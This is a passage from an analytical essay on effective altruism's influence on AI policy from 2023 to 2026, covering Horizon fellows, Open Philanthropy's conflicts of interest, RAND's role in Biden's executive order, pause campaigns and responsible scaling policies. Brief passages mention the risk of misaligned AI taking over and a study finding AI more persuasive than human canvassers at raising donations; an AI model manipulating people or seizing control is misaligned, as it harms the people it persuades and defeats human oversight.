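The denials also don't quite answer Stretton's point. Zwetsloot denied that donors direct the fellows, but a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. That is why a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside even if no one has proved bias. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares when he took charge of the Taskforce. Moskovitz kept his until 2025, when he moved a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally,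 although the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The conflict is documented, but the claim that fellows acted on it is an inference. Cruz had every reason to look for a case of a Horizon fellow influencing a policy in Anthropic's favour, but cited none.

### Present harms and licences

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected in the October article to what he saw as a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about", on the grounds that AI would take over the world, "Terminator, blah blah blah". He also asked what the claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone could be.

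The Chronicle raised a version of this with Zwetsloot, who said that fellows and their hosts set their own agendas. He mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and one who had helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Horizon's director chose these examples, so they don't show what most fellows did. The executive order is better evidence, because Tristan Williams's lists on the Forum had twice as many of its measures under other issues as under existential risk. If the network was trying to crowd present harms out of American policy, it had made little progress by the end of October. It may still have drawn money and attention away from those harms in ways that a list of measures cannot show.

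The third dispute was about licensing, under which a company would need the government's permission to build or release the most powerful models. Critics suspected that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, disagreed. He told Politico that rules aimed at frontier models would put "unique hurdles and costs" on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not on start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems were less dangerous. Venkatasubramanian thought that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage.

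They were talking about different competitors. Levine is right about a start-up that doesn't want to build a frontier model, since it would never need a licence. But a start-up that wants to overtake OpenAI has to cross the threshold at some point. If compliance then cost $10 million a year, a company with billions could easily pay it, but a challenger that had raised $100 million would spend a tenth of that every year. How much this matters depends on the price of the licence and on whether the regulator is quick and fair, which neither man could know because the scheme did not exist. The executive order asked companies for reports but did not require a licence.

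### The thread on the Forum

A Forum member posted a link to the article and described "a lot of implications" that Open Philanthropy and EA were extending "shadowy tendrils into government policy". The post received 36 karma and eight comments. The post on the executive order two weeks later received four times the karma and the same number of comments.

Several commenters thought the coverage was unfair. One believed that Politico had a history of writing about EA in bad faith and held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. Another said that effective altruists had "spilled heaps of words" on each of Venkatasubramanian's questions, and that the reporter could have learned this from a few minutes of searching. A third was tired of critics who seemed never to have talked to an effective altruist and who left out the movement's work on present-day problems. A commenter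 also thought Levine had made "a really good point" about licensing, and was frustrated that the article followed it with a rebuttal that gave no argument.

The complaint about licensing has some merit, because "pole position" is a prediction and the article gave none of Venkatasubramanian's reasons for it. The complaint about research is weaker, because the few minutes of searching that the commenter recommended would have given a reporter a worse opinion of the movement. The commenter tried it and found that the top result for "effective altruism AI" was a very negative article in Wired and that most of the first page was sceptical or hostile.

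Bad faith is even harder to show, because Politico treated effective altruists as it treated other rich funders of government staff. In 2022 it reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund jobs in Biden's administration, and on 3 December 2023 Bordelon wrote about congressional staff whose funding came from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

One commenter disliked sneering at EA but called the point about Open Philanthropy's ties through investments, board seats and marriage "a very reasonable thing to say". People who trusted the funder less were not necessarily arguing in bad faith. The same commenter had a "70% hunch" that Horizon would look no worse than other companies and foundations that court Congress, and asked for evidence either way, but nobody supplied any. Politico's stories about Schmidt, Google and Microsoft support the hunch, though a common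 arrangement can still be a conflict of interest.

The longest dissent came from a member who expected downvotes for it. The member wrote that Open Philanthropy's influence on Congress was "a fact", and that its preference for catastrophic risks over global health was too. The member said effective altruists had written thousands of posts on the dangers of AI, but had written them for one another, using jargon and assuming that readers already accepted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the subject. The member argued that complaining about journalists would achieve nothing until the movement learned to make its case to other people.

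When someone asked what uncomfortable questions a journalist might raise, the member replied that forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive varied enormously, and that the case for spending so much on its risks rested on arguments without data. The member added that effective altruists measured the results of malaria charities very carefully, but that their evaluation of AI safety work was "non-existent at worse and not good at best".

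That was the best criticism in the thread, and it resembles Venkatasubramanian's. Its strongest point, which nobody in the thread answered, was about measuring results. A malaria charity can count deaths as well as nets. Horizon can count placements, but nobody can say how much safer a fellow's year in the Senate makes the world.

### RAND and the executive order

Bordelon wrote about the subject again in December, in "Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order". Cruz summarised the report in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also released. According to Cruz, Politico had found that a senior information scientist and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order, which contained the reporting rule for large models. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial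 recommendations for some provisions.

In both accounts, RAND contributed to the order, and the dispute is over how much of it RAND wrote. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and "a key executive action" due the following week. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. This overlap suggests that RAND influenced the text, but the hearing took place less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when much of it had probably been written. The official may have been recommending measures that RAND already knew were coming.

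Open Philanthropy's part is even less certain. The October gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting, though the April one could have helped. Matheny decided how to spend both, so the donor is less likely to have ordered the work, but Matheny's own connections matter more. He was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, and he sat on Horizon's board. Tasha McCauley, who had a part-time post at RAND, was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. The White House could reject whatever RAND sent. The rule also imposed duties on Anthropic and OpenAI, though that is not very reassuring if Venkatasubramanian is right about licensing.

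Cruz is a poor guide to what this meant. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and spent much of the letter on an alleged plan to censor conservatives. Two months earlier he had written to four agencies about borrowed staff, and announced it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He argued there that outsiders might have done the agencies' work, because the agencies had finished all the order's 180-day tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Perhaps they had, but existing staff could have done it too. The National Science Foundation alone wanted money for 1,630 positions under the Personnel Act, so most such loans have nothing to do with effective altruism.

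Bordelon ended the year with an article on lawmakers' objections to an AI grant for a "tech-linked think tank" and another on the culture clash between Silicon Valley's AI campaigners and Washington. A Forum member listed the articles in the series to help anyone who wanted to write a reply. Another member agreed that this was the only legitimate reason for the list, and wondered who would read the replies.

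### Horizon since 2023

Horizon is now much larger than the programme Bordelon described. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation written to encourage donations, reports more than 50 fellows. All who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. To argue that Congress needs the help, the evaluation quotes Cruz himself, who said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. By November 2025 Horizon had placed 15 fellows in congressional offices, nine of them with Republicans, and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments.

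Horizon's income has grown faster. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. The largest donor was Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, which gave $11.8 million in a single grant in 2023. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Zwetsloot had said that Horizon would need a wide range of funders, and it has 11 named funders. But another $14 million, almost half the total, came through two of them, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors who need not be named, so outsiders cannot tell how far Horizon still depends on people linked to EA.

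The Washington Examiner came closer than Politico to connecting fellows with particular policies. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had worked on "supporting export controls" on technology, and another who had studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Many effective altruists favour chip controls, but so do national-security hawks, and a source close to Horizon said that fellows disagree about the controls. The profiles are good evidence that fellows worked on policies the movement cares about, but not that Congress would have acted differently without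 the fellows.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner used released documents to report on an earlier hire. While serving in the White House, Matheny had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Personnel Act. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan said he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

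Two details weaken the suggestion that Moskovitz had bought a policy for Anthropic. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. And Open Philanthropy made its first and largest grant to CSET in January 2019, two years before Anthropic's first funding round.

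## Whether the influence helped or hurt

Politico's sources worried that effective altruists had too much influence on AI policy. Some of the angriest critics on the Forum thought members were wasting what influence they had by asking for far too little. Others feared that members would accidentally do serious damage.

### Quiet influence or public pressure

Holly Elmore had organised EA groups at Harvard and worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities before she left to run PauseAI US, which campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until it is safe to continue. She argued in 2023 that the EA movement was using only half the available methods. Its members took jobs at AI companies or worked quietly in Washington, a habit they had formed when the public would have laughed at a campaign about AI risk, but she thought the public was now more receptive. In a YouGov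 poll that spring, 58 to 61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the poll.

Elmore thought public pressure would also help the insiders. On the funding site Manifund, Elmore asked how good evaluations could ever be "if they are designed not to piss off the labs". The UK's Taskforce had this problem because it could test models only with the companies' consent.

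Elmore's charge against the funders came later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (2025). She wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that she now knew it had done so to serve Anthropic's interests, but she didn't say how she knew. Open Philanthropy does have ties to Anthropic, but they don't show why it turned her down. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she gave a less sinister reason for rejected grant applications, that protests were not to the grantmakers' taste. Some funders near the movement did support her. In the comments on a 2023 post about activism, she credited Lightspeed Grants and some individual donors with paying for her work, and her later funders included the Future of Life Institute.

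Other members had tactical reasons for caution. One asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the extinction statement if pause protests had begun six months earlier. Another quoted Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk. Shulman thought a pause would do more good later, when AI was more dangerous, and that asking for one early would use up political capital. He preferred measures like Biden's executive order. Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he was objecting to unilateral pauses. She also said nobody can time a campaign so that it succeeds at the last safe moment. The revocation of Biden's order within fifteen months supports her second point.

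In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) of Conjecture said that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence to stop, but publicly backed milder policies to seem reasonable. They called this lying, since they counted hiding a belief as a lie if it predictably misleads people. It also hurt their lobbying, because when Leahy and Alfour asked politicians for a halt, they heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them.

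In the most upvoted reply on the Forum, a commenter rejected the definition, arguing that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and is dishonest only if they conceal their preference for $20. That is right, but Leahy and Alfour were complaining about people who did conceal their preferences. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a LessWrong dialogue, OliviaJ agreed that such silence makes it harder for everyone else to be honest. OliviaJ had once held a very similar view, but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington, and thought the talk of lying and cowardice was "off".

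Two days after the post appeared on the Forum, Open Philanthropy's co-founder met its demand. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world above 10% if companies developed AI soon and on their current course. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

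Karnofsky worried about the kind of pause that campaigners would actually get. If a law banned large training runs for two years but let engineers keep improving chips and algorithms, a company could put two years of improvements into a single run when the ban ended. The jump in ability might be larger and harder to foresee than if nobody had paused. He thought an American moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably still be good, but that one based on executive orders the next president was likely to overturn would be bad.

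He preferred responsible scaling policies because people who disagree about the danger can all support them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is far off can still agree that a company should stop if its model reaches a stated level of danger. He expected laws to go further than the companies' own promises, and said so to avoid giving anyone an excuse not to regulate. He also thought at least someone should try public advocacy, if only to learn whether it could mobilise people. He was speaking for himself, but his view makes it harder to understand why the funder he had co-founded left public advocacy to others.

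Past protests offer some evidence on whether such a campaign could work. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked at protests against six technologies. He estimated that protests raised the chance of Britain's 2019 climate policies by 40 to 70 percentage points, of Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops by 30 to 50, and of Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons by 1 to 15. Harrison had spent only two to four hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests.

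A commenter pointed out that Harrison had miscalculated the effect of protests by subtracting the chance of success without them from 100%, as if protests had made success certain. If the chance was 40% without protests and 60% with them, they added 20 percentage points, but Harrison's method gives 60. Harrison accepted the criticism and edited the post. A bigger problem is that Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have worked, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often protest fails.

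Another commenter under *Efficacy of AI Activism* objected that none of these campaigns had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important to national competition. Harrison replied that German energy firms had lost even though they stood to gain about €73 billion from keeping nuclear plants open, but agreed that AI mattered more strategically. Harrison was also pessimistic about a pause because few politicians supported it. Genetically modified crops seemed the best comparison, since they were profitable and no disaster had turned people against them. Harrison studied the protests against these crops in a companion piece, *Go Mobilize*.

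The public campaign has stayed small. At the end of 2025 PauseAI US had three staff and a budget of $440,000. Elmore complained that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea. Campaigners have also had trouble with extreme activists in their own movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI is a separate group whose founders Elmore says she threw out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence.

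It is hard to say which strategy works better, because one of them had most of the money.

### Harm at scale

In a 2024 talk at an EA conference in Boston, Richard Ngo, who had worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, divided the movement's history into three waves. People worked out ideas until about 2013, then founded organisations, and then began to affect national politics. He worried that habits from the second wave had become dangerous in the third. A founder can gamble on a huge success because the worst outcome is usually bankruptcy, but someone who shapes a law can do as much harm as good.

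He cited environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for blocking nuclear power, delaying clean energy projects through environmental reviews, and opposing golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He then listed ways AI safety might go equally wrong. Campaigners might speed AI up, or stall research into how models work by restricting open models. They might concentrate control of AI in a few hands, which would make a takeover easier. Badly designed rules could keep companies from using safety techniques, and relations between the United States and China could worsen.

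Commenters on the Forum thought Ngo's history of the environmental movement was one-sided. One pointed out that the movement had also cleaned up air and water, and Ngo admitted that it was sloppy to say without qualification that the movement "caused" climate change. Another corrected his comparison of American and European growth, which he had used in an argument about bureaucracy. Between 2000 and 2022, the American economy grew 55% and the European Union's grew 35%, but the American population grew about 20% and the EU's about 5%, so growth per person was nearly the same.

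The warning is more convincing than the history, but it is mostly untested, because nearly everything on Ngo's list would require strong regulation and Congress has not passed a law that restrains frontier models. The exception is China, where US limits on chip sales have taken effect. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, helped design them. One Forum member called the limits a step in the right direction but worried that the US wanted to hold China back rather than slow AI down, and that China would now treat AI as a race. If that happened, people linked to EA share the blame with the many officials who wanted the controls for other reasons.

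### Whether the warnings sped AI up

The first item on Ngo's list is the most painful for effective altruists. In a 2025 essay in the magazine *Palladium* on the "failed strategy" of AI doomers, Ben Landau-Taylor argued that people who feared AI had mainly accelerated it. Anyone who says that a machine could soon outthink humanity and decide its future is also telling ambitious readers that it is the most important thing they could build. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known forecaster of AI doom, had helped DeepMind get funded and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Leahy and Alfour did not think it was a coincidence that all three companies had ties to the AI safety community.

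The usual reply is that somebody would have built these systems anyway. Google researchers trying to improve translation published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Altman also had reason to enjoy crediting a critic with helping. A Forum member answering Elmore said that only a minority of effective altruists were accelerationists, but conceded that some early thinkers on AI safety had hoped to build a safe system themselves.

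Even so, the warnings very likely had some effect on the companies' early years, when money and talent for such work were scarce. The policy work of 2023 came after ChatGPT had already persuaded investors, so the declaration at Bletchley Park probably added little there. It may have done more to persuade governments. Sunak discussed extinction and promised a supercomputer in the same speech, and a minister who hears that a technology will decide the future may well want more of it.

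### Party politics and openness

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had made AI policy more partisan. He wrote there that, as far as he could tell from what he had heard, it would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He put this down to Dustin Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party and thought it gave organisations a strong reason to avoid Republicans. Someone replied that the Horizon Institute placed fellows with both parties.

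Habryka then narrowed the claim, saying that the funder would support explicitly bipartisan groups and that many of its staff wanted to fund more on the right. But he said Horizon's grant might be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly thanked Horizon, while thanks from a prominent Democrat would do no harm. He also thought Horizon kept its funding partly by saying little in public and accommodating the funder's wishes about its messages.

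By late 2025 most of Horizon's congressional fellows worked for Republicans, so any pressure from the funder did not keep fellows away from the right, though it could still have kept Horizon quiet. Habryka's evidence is hearsay, and nobody has yet seen what would happen in his example. He also judges EA harshly. In a thread JWS started about an EA conference, he wrote that most EA community building was bad for the world and that he wished the community would disband.

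The silence Habryka described at Horizon fits a wider habit. Pham (2024), in *On Owning Our EA Affiliation*, argued that too many people who benefit from effective altruism hide their connection to it. Each benefits from keeping quiet because the label can lose them a job or a meeting, and it had once helped lose Pham a job. But when everyone does this, the public hears of EA only when something goes wrong. Pham described an AI governance group that had always been open about its founders' ties to EA and its Open Philanthropy money. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in November 2023, in a dispute that many people blamed on EA, the group's contacts asked it for an explanation and didn't seem to trust it less.

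Some members had better reasons than fear for not identifying themselves as EAs. A development economist who did not think AI risk was a big deal wrote that saying "I'm an EA" in the San Francisco Bay Area would make people assume the opposite. Another commenter thought it unfair to ask ordinary members to risk their careers for a name that powerful members such as Sam Bankman-Fried had damaged.

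Pham's argument is strongest for people with power over policy. A funder that pays for Senate staff has a duty to explain its social circle that an economist who studies malaria does not have. In a review of the Forum's best posts of 2024, JWS worried that AI safety had a "legitimacy problem" and praised Pham for doing the opposite of those who were quietly leaving the movement.

### What lasted

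President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules the previous September but never finalized them. Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, complaining of "Radical Leftwing ideas", which suggests that the order was revoked because it was Biden's. A less partisan movement would probably not have saved it.

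A California law of September 2025 kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The movement's role is easier to see here than in the order, because the political arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored a tougher bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before signing the milder one.

The AI Safety Institute that Sunak created outlived his government. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to study serious risks such as cyberattacks, but not bias or free speech. Although the new name dropped "safety", the institute's work moved closer to what effective altruists had wanted, and further from the present harms that Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared they would crowd out. Ministers may have been thinking mostly of Washington. Days earlier, Vice President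 JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

The institute still tests models and also funds alignment research. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The movement can claim some credit for the institute's staff, many of whom came from a field it had funded. But two prime ministers, who had plenty of other advice, made the decisions to create and keep the institute.

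The company commitments are the best case for EA's influence. In October 2023 Karnofsky wrote that he had spent much of the past few months trying to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which only Anthropic then had. Seven months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies and to halt work on a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Most of them published something. California's law and a European code of practice then included provisions for similar documents, much as Karnofsky had hoped when he described industry promises as a minimum for regulation.

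The promise to stop training has done worse. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. Nate Soares had predicted this difficulty just before the Bletchley summit. The change also supports Leahy and Alfour, who had said that companies would use these policies to make scaling look safe. Because a company can rewrite such a policy when it becomes inconvenient, the policy is useful for disclosure but a poor substitute for a pause.

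The summits continued after Bletchley but drifted away from its subject, AI safety. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and Britain and the United States refused to sign its statement. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, which the Bletchley governments had commissioned, has continued throughout. Effective altruists neither ran the summits nor chose their hosts, so they deserve little credit for Bletchley or blame for the summits that followed.

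By late 2026 the argument was back where it had been in 2023, but with more powerful people on the worried side. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, so Britain, which held the first summit, still has no such law. The compact sounds like something a Forum member might have drafted in 2023, but so many scientists and company heads now say the same things that the resemblance is only weak evidence of the Forum's influence.

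Harrison had thought a pause lacked powerful allies. Some people at AI companies later became allies, though they wanted something milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause but delayed Anthropic's next training run by at least six weeks.

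Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". When critics said the same of the extinction statement, Forum members could answer that most signatories were academics. That answer doesn't work for Amodei, who runs one of the companies the rules would cover. A compulsory wait would delay Anthropic, but it would also hold back any rival trying to overtake it.
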